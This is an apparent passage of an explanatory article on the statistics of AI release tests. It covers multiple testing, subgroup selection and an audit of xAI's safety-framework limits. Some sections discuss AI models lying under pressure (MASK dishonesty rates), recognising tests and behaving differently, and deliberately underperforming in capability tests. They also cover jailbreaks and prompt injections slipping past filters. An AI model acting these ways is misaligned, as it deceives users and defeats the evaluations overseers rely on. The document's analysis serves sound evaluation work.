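If a model must pass in every language before release, adding languages makes it harder for an unsafe model to be released, so the developer can test each language at the full 5% level. If the developer instead releases the model only in the languages where it passes, each added language gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, so the tests need a correction for multiple testing.

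This developer could have seen the problem in the full results. Over all 8,000 prompts, the score averages 6% with a standard error of 0.27 points, almost four standard errors above the limit. When true rates hardly differ between languages, the overall score estimates each language's rate better than that language's own score does. But the model may really be safer in some languages, and the developer wants to find them.

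### Restricting the language with the worst score

If the developer looks for the worst language instead, chance errors exaggerate the harm. With 20 languages that each have a true rate of 6%, the highest score averages about 8.2%, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. With a known standard error, the ordinary 95% lower bound for that language is above its true rate in 64% of tests. The developer might then block Polish and leave 19 equally harmful languages available.

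A developer who adds a safety filter for Polish and tests it on new prompts can also overestimate its effect. Even if the filter does nothing, the score will fall from 8.2% to 6% on average, so the filter will seem to have removed a quarter of the harm. The developer can measure the filter's real effect by running the model with and without it on the same new prompts.

Small groups are the most likely to have extreme scores. If the true rate is 6%, a language tested on 50 prompts has a 19% chance of scoring 2% or less and an 18% chance of scoring 10% or more. With 400 prompts, the combined chance of these two results is about 0.1%. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) notes the same tendency in clinical trials, where an unrestricted search for the largest effect tends to select the smallest subgroups allowed.

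### Star signs in a heart trial

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The two treatment groups were almost the same size. The investigators also divided the patients by star sign. EBCTCG, a collaboration of breast cancer researchers, uses the resulting deaths as an example of what chance can produce:

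| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but it seemed useless for patients born under Gemini or Libra. Twelve signs form 66 possible pairs, so at least one pair will probably look odd. A doctor who acted on this result would have withheld an effective drug from about a sixth of patients.

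An earlier trial, ISIS-1, produced the opposite error. The drug atenolol appeared to reduce deaths in the first two days by 71% among patients born under Leo, compared with 30% among all patients. When the investigators counted deaths over the first eight days, only patients born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

Nobody believes that star signs change how well aspirin works, so the error is easy to recognize. A real difference between languages is more plausible, because a model may have had much less safety training in some of them. A chance difference between languages is therefore harder to dismiss, although it is just as likely to occur.

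Clinical researchers therefore need more than a striking result to make a formal claim about a subgroup. *Valid Data‐Driven Subgroup Selection With Uniform Guarantees in Clinical Trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conditions. Researchers name the subgroups before the study, often because of earlier evidence, plan a large enough sample in each, and fix the correction for multiple tests in advance. They treat other subgroup findings as hypotheses for further study. The paper quotes Senn and Harrell, who compare choosing a subgroup after seeing the results to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of naming a horse.

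An AI developer that finds an unusually safe or harmful group outside its list of languages can likewise test that group on new prompts before deciding anything.

### Groups fixed in advance

When the developer has listed the groups, it can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. In this setting, that is the expected proportion of opened languages that are unsafe. For 20 languages and a 5% target, the procedure works as follows:

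1. For each language, calculate the p-value for the hypothesis that its true rate of harmful answers is 5% or more.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 5% × 1/20, the next with 5% × 2/20, and so on.
4. Find the last language in the ranking whose p-value is at or below its cut-off. Open that language and every language ranked above it.

Suppose the five best languages give 7, 9, 10, 10 and 12 harmful answers in 400, and the others give 13 or more.

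| Rank | Harmful answers | p-value | Cut-off | Ordinary 95% upper bound | Adjusted 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.06% | 0.25% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.42% | 0.50% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.94% | 0.75% | 4.2% | 4.97% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.94% | 1.00% | 4.2% | 4.97% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.6% | 1.25% | 4.8% | not opened |

The developer opens the first four languages. The third is above its cut-off but passes because the fourth is below its own. Dividing the 5% equally among the 20 languages would open only the first, and applying the bound rule to each language separately would open all five.

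The last column shows the false-coverage adjustment of Benjamini and Yekutieli. If the developer selects $R$ of $m$ groups and wants at most a share $q$ of the reported bounds to be wrong on average, it reports bounds with confidence level

$$1-\frac{Rq}{m}.$$

For 4 of 20 languages and a 5% target, the confidence level is $1-4\times0.05/20$, or 99%. If we calculated 99% bounds for all 20 languages, 0.2 of them would be wrong on average. Even if every wrong bound belonged to one of the four selected languages, an average of 0.2 in 4, or 5%, of the reported bounds would be wrong.

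The adjustment also works if the developer opened the four languages with the point rule. With a known standard error and 20 languages at 6%, the opened languages would have an average adjusted bound of about 7%, well above the limit they passed. Publishing these bounds would show users that the test had not established that the languages were safe.

The next table compares the rules for opening languages when all 20 have the same true rate and independent results.

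| Rule | All at 6%: chance of opening any | All at 5%: chance of opening any | All at 3%: average number opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule | 98% | nearly 100% | 20 |
| Bound rule, each at 5% | 8% | 52% | 12 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.2% | 3.5% | 9 |
| 5% divided by 20 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows release in three times as many safe languages as dividing the error level among the languages does, and it is nearly as strict when every language is unsafe. It allows more releases because its cut-offs loosen as more languages pass. When many languages are safe, one mistaken release is a small share of the total.

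However, the loosening also lets a developer help doubtful languages pass by adding easy ones. Suppose 15 languages are so safe that they always pass, and the other five are exactly at the limit. The procedure then opens at least one of those five in 16% of tests. The false discovery rate is still only about 1%, because the 15 safe languages make up most of the languages opened.

These methods also don't guarantee anything about a particular language given that the developer opened it. All the adjusted bounds in the first table are below 5%, so if any of those four languages is unsafe, its bound must be wrong, as with the bound rule. The developer can give Polish speakers a stronger guarantee by testing Polish on new prompts after opening it.

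### The best-looking group on a fixed list

Sometimes the developer wants to open only the group that looks safest. Guo and He developed a method for the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers pick from a fixed list the subgroup with the largest estimated benefit. The method uses a bootstrap to correct the estimate for the selected subgroup and gives a lower bound on that subgroup's true benefit.

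According to *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), Guo and He cover both the effect in the truly best subgroup and the effect in the subgroup selected using the data. An AI developer that has chosen to release its model in Polish needs the effect in the selected subgroup. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) offers corrections for both quantities in data from outside randomized trials, where researchers must also adjust for many background variables and that adjustment can itself introduce bias.

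These methods require a fixed list of subgroups. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* points out that Guo and He's guarantee doesn't cover a search that would have produced a different list from slightly different data. A developer doesn't have a fixed list if they read the transcripts and then define a group such as "medical questions in Polish longer than 50 words".

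### Groups found by searching the data

Searching for subgroups creates a larger bias because a program can adjust a group's boundaries until it contains favourable errors. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this with regression trees, which divide data into regions with similar outcomes. When all regions had the same true average, nominal 90% confidence intervals for a selected region contained that average only 36% of the time.

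Splitting the data solves the problem but uses part of it only for the search and the rest only for the test. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, propose a method that learns from more of the data before it tests a group. The name comes from sculpture, because the analyst starts with the whole population and keeps cutting pieces away. Applied to a chatbot, it would work like this:

1. Reveal the graded answers to a random part of the prompts. Use them to predict harm from features such as language, topic and length.
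2. Remove the kinds of prompt with the highest predicted harm from the region under consideration, until the cut exposes at least one new answer.
3. Use the exposed answers to improve the prediction, then cut again. Keep all answers inside the remaining region hidden.
4. When the region looks safe enough, test it with part of the 5% error budget. If it passes, open the model for that region and stop. Otherwise cut further and test again.

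The analyst can use any prediction method and change it at every step. Since only answers outside the region influence its boundary, the hidden answers inside behave like a new random sample from the region. Cheng and colleagues call such a region "untarnished". Analysts can't use this procedure if they have already read all the answers, and they can't put back a piece after cutting it away.

Testing several regions needs a correction because each contains the next. If test $t$ has error level $\alpha_t$, the levels must satisfy

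$$1-\prod_t(1-\alpha_t)\le 0.05.$$

Two tests at 2.5% each have a combined error probability of 4.94%. The second test must also account for the region having failed the first. Suppose the first test covers 400 prompts and allows 11 harmful answers, and the region fails because it has at least 12. If the analyst then removes 100 prompts and finds four harmful answers among them, the other 300 must contain at least eight.

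A region exactly at the 5% limit gives eight or fewer harmful answers in 300 prompts 3.4% of the time, which exceeds the 2.5% the test allows. But the analyst already knows from the first test that the number is at least eight. Given at least eight, the chance of exactly eight is 1.8%, so a region with eight harmful answers passes. If the analyst ignored the first test, the cut-off would be seven, which this region could no longer achieve. For yes-or-no outcomes such as harmful or harmless, the error guarantee is exact at any sample size if the prompts are independent draws from one population.

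Cheng and colleagues compared methods by their *utility*, the amount by which a region's average outcome exceeds the required level, multiplied by the region's share of the population. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and a required success rate of 90%, Chiseling's best utility was 40% to 150% higher than the next-best method's. The other methods included ordinary data splitting and a version that tests several nested regions, each with its best split. When the prediction method had the wrong form for the data, the advantage was 13% to 40%.

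Cheng and colleagues also used a real survey experiment with 36,501 responses. Americans were about 35 percentage points more likely to support a spending programme described as "assistance to the poor" than one described as "welfare". The methods searched for people on whom the wording had a larger effect. Chiseling's best utility was 32% to 141% higher than the next-best method's. The comparison repeatedly splits the same responses at random, so the researchers caution that they can't give reliable standard errors for all of it.

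On the full survey, with the required effect set at more than 45 points, Chiseling found a group of about 4% of respondents with an observed effect of 50 points. The guarantee covers the claim that the group's effect is above 45 points, but not the estimate of 50, which is subject to the winner's curse because the group had to pass the test.

The guarantee also applies to the region's average harm rate. If 90% of prompts in an opened region have a harm rate of 2% and the other 10% have a rate of 20%, the average is 3.8% and the region correctly counts as below the limit. Müller and colleagues instead look for groups in which *every* kind of patient meets the requirement. In one application, they look for patients whose risk of a side effect is low enough to skip monitoring after a dose, which is much like deciding where a chatbot can run without extra safeguards.

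This stronger guarantee requires stronger assumptions. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that, with continuous features, no method can control the error for every possible pattern of risk and still find useful groups. They assume either that a particular statistical model holds or that risk only rises, or only falls, as each feature increases. The second assumption is reasonable for a drug dose but much less so for the wording of a prompt.

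### Auditing many groups at once

A developer or outside auditor may need to check a finished model on many overlapping groups, such as every combination of language, age and topic. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish *certifying* a group, which means claiming that the model performs adequately for it, from *flagging* a group, or claiming that the model does not. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they use a different error rate for each.

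For certification, they limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of issuing any false certificate. Their method repeatedly resamples the test data and records the largest error over all groups, adjusted for group size. The resampling accounts for the fact that overlapping groups share data, so their errors tend to be correlated. Dividing the error level equally among the groups would ignore this correlation and certify fewer groups.

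The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can flag subgroups. In large samples, it provably controls the false discovery rate for separate groups, and for overlapping groups when each outcome is yes or no. The proof assumes that the auditor already knows the standard for comparison, such as a fixed limit on the harm rate.

They applied this to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They searched combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average. A false positive is a person whom the algorithm rated high-risk but who did not reoffend. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the audit flagged nearly every group of people under 25, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

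The certification guarantee is less reliable in small samples, which matters for release tests of ordinary size. In one simulation with a 10% target, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17% of 200 trials with 400 observations each, and in 9.5% with 1,600 each. If the outcome is yes or no and the list of groups is short, exact tests that divide the error level among the groups are safer, though they certify fewer groups.

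### Real harm in small groups

The main objection to strict corrections, such as dividing the error level among the tests, is that they can hide a real risk. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections in studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. It also recommends reporting both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and intervals.

The problem is worst in small groups. Suppose one of the 20 languages has a true harm rate of 15%, three times the limit, and the tester has only 50 prompts in it. A test for harm at the 5% significance level requires six harmful answers and detects the high rate 78% of the time. If the significance level is divided by 20, the test requires nine harmful answers and detects the high rate only 33% of the time. Pulling the language's score towards the overall average could also hide the high rate. *Commentary on*,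 a reply to a white paper on subgroups in drug trials, argues that regulators looking for signs of inconsistent effects should not assume that effects are consistent.

When a test looks for harm, a correction does let more unsafe languages through, as the objection says and as happened with the "no harm detected" rule. When a test decides whether to open a language, a correction keeps more unsafe languages out. A developer can therefore require stronger evidence to open a language than to flag one, as Cherian and Candès do. If it flags a language without a correction, it can run 400 new prompts before imposing a lasting restriction. A language at 15% would almost certainly fail again, while a language exactly at the limit would fail both tests less than 0.2% of the time. If the harm is serious, the developer can restrict the language during the second test.

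False restrictions still do harm, mostly to small groups. With 50 prompts, a language can't pass the bound rule at a 5% limit even if the model gives no harmful answers, because passing takes at least 59 prompts. Dividing the error level among 20 languages raises the minimum to 117. Speakers of a small language could therefore lose access to a safe model only because the evaluation included too few prompts in their language.

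Collecting more prompts in the small groups avoids this, and the choice of rule affects whether developers will do so. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures, based on statistical tests, that encourage developers to gather more data. A rule that keeps a language closed until the developer shows that it is safe also encourages this, unlike a rule that opens a language when no harm is detected.

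## What the release rules in AI safety frameworks guarantee

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Their rules are the closest real equivalents of the release rules described so far, but a reader has to translate them into statistical tests to find out what they guarantee. The translation depends on what the developer assumes until the evidence shows otherwise, whether sampling error affects the decision, how many versions the developer may test and how many attempts it may make, and who can change the threshold.

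### From numeric limits to judgement

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, set two numeric limits in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August. To be deployed, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie.

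xAI wrote of "maintaining" these rates, which could refer to the true rates. But the framework has no sample size, interval or confidence level, so in practice a developer can only compare the score with the limit. That is the point rule. A model exactly at the limit passes it about half the time, so the rule guarantees only that no unsafe model has much more than an even chance of passing a single test. Nothing in the framework limits the number of tests.

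The December version, renamed the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), kept both limits but added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. It gave the example of a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use that could still help trusted defenders more than attackers. This lets a developer treat a failed test as one consideration among several.

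Neither limit appears in the current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" with "appropriate safety margins" and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it can restrict access, add controls or reassess the risks.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
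|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limits | 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 | The same | None |
| Presumption | None; the score decides | None, and benefits may outweigh a bad score | Risks are unacceptable until xAI determines otherwise |
| Sampling error | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Safety margins of unstated size |
| Limit on attempts | None | None | None, and another round is an explicit option |
| Who can change the rule | xAI | xAI | xAI |

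As written, the newest version of xAI's framework has the strictest presumption, because xAI must establish that a risk is acceptable before proceeding. But outsiders can't check whether xAI has applied the standard correctly, because it includes no number to compare with the results.

Much of the new language comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI cites. Commitment 4 of the Code requires developers to set acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. Like an engineer's guard band, the margin gives more protection the wider it is. In the running example, a margin of half a percentage point would require a score below 4.5%. A model exactly at the 5% limit would pass 29% of the time, compared with 3.6% under the bound rule, which has a margin of about two points.

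Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They apply stronger safeguards to models that reach a threshold. A high score is therefore a warning sign, and the equivalent of a false release is failing to detect a capability that the model has. The developer may still be able to release a model that crosses a threshold, but under different conditions.

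### An audit of the dishonesty limit

The MASK limit is the easier of xAI's two limits to check, because the company published the scores and the number of questions. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the number of questions as 1,000 and defines the dishonesty rate as the share on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. The next table applies both release rules to the results for Grok 4, *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) and *Grok 4.1* (2025). The upper bounds are normal approximations that treat the 1,000 answers as independent.

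| Model and mode | Dishonesty rate | 95% upper bound | Point rule | Bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 45.6% | Pass | Pass |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 74.2% | Fail | Fail |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 49.6% | Pass | Pass |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 65.5% | Fail | Fail |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 51.6% | Pass | Fail |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 48.6% | Pass | Pass |

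Sampling error matters only for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. It scored 49%, which is below the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would score that low or lower about 27% of the time. To pass the bound rule, a model could give at most 473 dishonest answers. A model with a true dishonesty rate of 52% would pass the bound rule 0.2% of the time and the point rule 10% of the time. If xAI trained ten such versions with independent results, at least one would pass the point rule 64% of the time.

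Two of the six configurations were far above the limit, and xAI released both. Grok Code Fast 1 scored about 15 standard errors above the limit, and its model card is dated six days after the framework. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But in the same card, xAI wrote that it ran the test because people can use the model for general-purpose chat. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit has no exception for a model's intended use.

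xAI recommended that developers who need truthful answers from Grok 4 Fast turn on reasoning and add an instruction to be honest. The instruction lowered the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, but only from 63% to 54% without it. xAI's deployed system prompt didn't include the instruction. A limit needs to specify which modes and instructions it covers. If every mode must pass, xAI should have held back the non-reasoning mode. If one passing mode is enough, each additional mode gives an unsafe model another chance to pass.

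These releases also make it impossible to correct the published scores for selection. If xAI had followed the point rule, the truncated interval for a score of 49% would have an upper bound of about 57%, because the score is so close to the threshold. But xAI released models on both sides of the threshold, so its actual rule must have depended on something else, and we can't calculate a conditional bound without knowing that rule.

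There is no published case of the limit stopping a release. But companies usually write model cards only for models they are releasing, so xAI could have held back other models without publishing their scores.

The cards don't give the exact counts for most results, the number of versions that xAI tested or the correlation between similar questions, all of which the audit needs. If the questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the upper bound for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning would rise from 49.6% to 50.6%, and the model would also fail the bound rule. xAI tested a "near-final" checkpoint of that model, so the guarantee would not cover later changes.

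Even a precise score could be misleading here because MASK counts a lie only when a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently. Suppose a model is dishonest on 52% of questions, and further training makes its beliefs inconsistent on a random tenth of those questions. Its dishonesty rate falls to about 47%, which is low enough to pass the bound rule, although the model has not become more honest.

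### The missing sample size for restricted queries

xAI's other limit was the 1-in-20 limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported how often its input filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, failed to catch them. It missed 3% of biology queries and none of the chemistry queries, to two decimal places. When the queries included a prompt injection, an instruction meant to get past the safeguards, it missed 20% and 12%.

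The model may still refuse a query that passes the filter, so the whole system's answer rate could be lower than these figures. The framework doesn't specify whether disguised queries count towards the limit. If they do, the filter alone can't meet the limit, and the release decision depends on how often the model itself refuses.

Even the undisguised biology result isn't enough to apply the bound rule, because xAI did not publish the number of queries. At a 5% limit, nine misses in 300 queries would fail and twelve in 400 would pass, though both miss rates are 3%. According to the 2025 critique of the framework, xAI had not reported whether it met this limit.

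Later cards contain results for the full set of safeguards. According to the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (also called xAI), the system correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries. The biology figure could come from 47 refusals in 48 queries, which gives an exact upper bound of 9.5% on the answer rate, or from 979 in 1,000, which gives a bound of 3.0%. The successor model refused 100% of both kinds in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), but a perfect result establishes an answer rate below 5% only with at least 59 queries.

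Developers can easily publish a margin of error with each result. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. The previous model's rate was 0.05%, plus or minus 0.07 points, so the slight increase may well be due to chance. Both intervals extend below zero, which a refusal rate cannot, but readers can still judge the precision of the results much better with them than from the percentages alone.

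### "No evidence" and "cannot rule out"

The effect of a capability threshold depends heavily on how the developer treats an uncertain result. The developer may apply the safeguards only when there is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, which corresponds to the "no harm detected" rule. Alternatively, it may apply them unless it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, as under the bound rule.

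A developer can correctly report both that it has no significant evidence that a model crossed a threshold and that it cannot rule out a crossing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, which is about 21 challenges. Suppose a framework set its threshold at a true success rate of 60%. The one-sided 95% bounds for 21 successes are roughly 40% and 66%, and the threshold lies between them.

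With 40 challenges, the two approaches lead to different decisions for any result from 19 to 29 successes. Under the first approach, the developer applies safeguards only after 30 or more successes, so a model with a true success rate of 65% is missed in 88% of tests. The second approach misses that model in about 1% of tests, but it also leads to safeguards in 68% of tests of a model with a true rate of 50%, which is below the threshold. A developer who finds this rate of unnecessary safeguards too high can run a larger test, which narrows the range of uncertain results.

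xAI used neither approach for this result. It reasoned that because Grok 4.20 did not exceed the best existing models, it did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. This resembles a comparison with the incumbent, except that the incumbent is the whole industry, and it allows the same gradual drift from one release to the next.

OpenAI took the more cautious approach in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It did not have to show that the model had reached that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called it the company's first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began a limited release and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The finding therefore changed who could use those capabilities but did not prevent the model's release.

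SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on tests of dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge. The FAIF is the company's framework, but the June 2026 version has no numeric thresholds for these tests. The model answered 67.4% of questions correctly on a test of virology troubleshooting, and xAI had earlier reported that human experts scored 22.1% on it. A reader can't tell how far the model's score was below the threshold, or whether a reasonable upper bound on that score would also have been below it.

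### Choosing how to score the answers

A developer can also select a favourable result after the test by choosing how to score it. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under different scoring choices: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR described the figures as not robust.

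If a framework required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, one working week, the model would be below the threshold under one scoring method and above it under the other two. A confidence interval for any one method would not include the uncertainty about which method to use. METR avoided selective reporting by publishing all three figures, but a developer could place the model below the threshold by reporting only the lowest.

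The same choice can undermine a harm test. Suppose a team can grade the same 400 answers in three defensible ways, each with its own random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the team chooses a method beforehand, the 6% model passes the point rule about 26% of the time. If the team instead uses the lowest of the three scores, the chance rises to about 46%, even with no falsified grades or added prompts.

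xAI has changed its scoring of MASK twice. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version and reported a dishonesty rate of 27%. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role, and reported 0.67%. It described this figure as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Excluding role-play is a reasonable change, because an actor who says something false isn't lying. But a limit of 1 in 2 designed for the old scoring would be almost meaningless for the new one. Since the models differ as well as the scoring, the results also can't show how much more honest the new model is.

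A share of 1,000 single answers would be a multiple of 0.1%, so SpaceXAI must have calculated the 0.67% from a different number of answers or averaged several runs. The next model scored 1.90%, in a table that the company corrected five days after publishing the card. Without the number of answers, nobody can calculate whether dishonesty really increased between the two models or the difference is due to chance.

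Results can also depend on which attacks a tester chooses. SpaceXAI published results for two sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on SpaceXAI's standard set but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on the other set, StrongREJECT. A release rule based only on the standard set could have led to the opposite conclusion from one based only on StrongREJECT.

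A framework can prevent this kind of selection by specifying the scoring method before the test. If the developer later finds a fault in the method, it can publish the results under both versions and apply the corrected version to the next model. The developer may need to correct an obvious error immediately, but should then test the candidate again on new prompts.

### Errors that remain in a fresh test

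Many critics of current safety tests worry less about sampling error than about whether the tests measure the right thing. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", so meeting the limit is little evidence of safety. If this is right, adding questions or using a stricter bound would make the result more precise without making it much better evidence of safety.

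A test can also miss what a model can do if the tester uses weak instructions, omits useful tools or stops too early. This problem of *elicitation* usually makes a dangerous capability look smaller than it is. Test software can also contain mistakes. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that a wrong setting had limited its earlier refusal tests to English, although the full set covered six languages. In those earlier tests, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had answered 0% of harmful requests, to two decimal places. On the multilingual set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without it.

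xAI warned that the results were not directly comparable, so some of that increase may come from differences between the models. But the possible error is large compared with the sampling error, and drawing another English-only set would not have removed it. The set contains several thousand prompts, and with 3,000 independent prompts the standard error at a rate of 7% would be about half a percentage point.

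Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as xAI warned in its 2025 framework. In its audit of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model mentioned being tested in 9% of cases, and noted that it might have recognised other tests without saying so. One Anthropic system card has sections on estimating a model's unspoken awareness of being tested and on deliberate underperformance in dangerous-capability tests.

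A model can affect a release decision even if it recognises only a small share of test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 6% of the time in use but none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 9% of prompts, its average score falls to 5.5%, which is still above the 5% limit. If it recognises more than one prompt in six, its average falls below the limit, and a larger test makes it more likely to pass. If it recognises half the prompts, its average is the same as the safe model's, 3%.

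These problems are a serious objection to treating a confidence bound as a complete measure of uncertainty, but selection still matters because a release rule selects for every kind of test error that favours release. Suppose each model has an error that stays the same whenever it takes a test of a particular design. For example, one model may be unusually good at recognising the tests, while another may confuse the automated grader. Suppose also that these errors average zero across models and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

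The score of the 6% model then varies for two reasons, the shared error and the 1.19 points of sampling error. Their combined standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{2^2+1.19^2}\approx2.33.$$

The threshold is 1 point below the true rate, or 0.43 combined standard deviations. By the formula for a truncated normal distribution, the model passes the point rule 33% of the time, and its average passing score is

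$$6-2.33\times\frac{\phi(-0.43)}{\Phi(-0.43)}\approx3.5\%.$$

Selection has made the score 2.5 points too low on average, compared with 1.7 points when there was only sampling error. The shared error accounts for $4/5.41$, or 74%, of the total variance and therefore for the same share of the bias. A test with fresh prompts but the same design removes only the sampling part. It gives an average score of

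$$6-0.74\times2.54\approx4.1\%.$$

The developer ran a fresh test, which is normally enough to remove selection bias, but the new score is still almost two points too low. It is below the 5% limit, so it would seem to confirm the release decision.

The bound rule also loses its guarantee if the bound includes only sampling error. By the normal approximation, the chances of release with a shared error of 2 points are:

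| Prompts | Model exactly at 5% | Model at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22% | 10% |
| 1,600 | 33% | 17% |

Without the shared error, the model at the limit would pass 5% of the time in both cases. Adding prompts makes it more likely to pass wrongly, because the margin for sampling error shrinks while the shared error stays the same size.

A developer that knew the size of the shared error could include it in the bound. With 1,600 prompts, the score would then have to be below about 1.6%, and a safe 3% model would pass only about 25% of the time. If the developer instead split the 1,600 prompts among four tests with different designs, and the four design errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2. The score would then have to be below about 3.1%, and the safe model would pass about 55% of the time.

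These figures are rough, because harm rates can't be negative and real design errors may not be independent. Using different prompts in four tests would help little if all four used the same faulty grader. The size of the shared error is also hard to estimate without an independent measure of how the model behaves in real use. But the calculation suggests that a developer that already has a fairly large test should often spend any additional money on a different kind of test.

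### Judgement and fixed limits

The best argument for using judgement is that a fixed limit can be wrong. A developer may find that a benchmark measures something unimportant, or that a model has learned to recognise the benchmark. xAI now considers how robust its evaluation methods were and uses findings from expert red teams. A rule that made xAI ignore this evidence because a model had passed MASK would be dangerous.

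Judgement can also prevent a pointless rejection. Someone who uses Grok Code Fast 1 only to edit software may be at little risk from its answers to MASK questions. Before testing the model, xAI could have written an exception for coding models into its framework, with a clear definition of a coding model and a way to prevent general use. The limit would still have applied to general assistants. When a developer makes an exception after seeing a score, readers can't tell whether the reason was the intended use or the bad score.

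The cost to an error guarantee depends on what reviewers can do. Suppose a test releases 5% of unsafe models and 60% of safe ones. Reviewers then either waive some failures or block some models that passed. The rates in the first column are invented:

| Role of the reviewers | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | A release divides the odds that a model is unsafe by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 12 |
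| Waive 10% of failures at random | 14.5% | 64% | 4.4 |
| Waive 2% of unsafe and 30% of safe failures | 6.9% | 72% | 10 |
| Block 50% of unsafe and 10% of safe passes | 2.5% | 54% | 22 |

Skilled reviewers who can waive failures release more safe models with only a small increase in false releases. But this assumes they are skilled, which the original test doesn't check, and commercial pressure could lead them to waive far more failures than planned. If they can waive any failure, the 5% guarantee no longer limits false releases.

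Reviewers who can only block a release can't raise the false-release rate, however poor their judgement. At worst, they keep safe models from users. A framework could therefore require a model to pass a fixed test and also let reviewers veto its release. The reviewers could consider test awareness, unexpected behaviour and any other evidence without weakening the statistical guarantee.

This arrangement is less flexible when the fixed limit is too strict, because the developer would have to change the limit for future models, announce the change before testing them, and collect new data for any model that had already failed. The registries proposed for test plans could also hold dated versions of the rule and record every exception.

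The record should also include unsuccessful versions. xAI evaluated Grok 4.20 throughout its training, and *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports a significant improvement over the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 tested by LatchBio, an outside evaluator. Such testing helps a developer correct faults before release, but the final version still needs to be tested on unseen prompts, ideally with a different test design.
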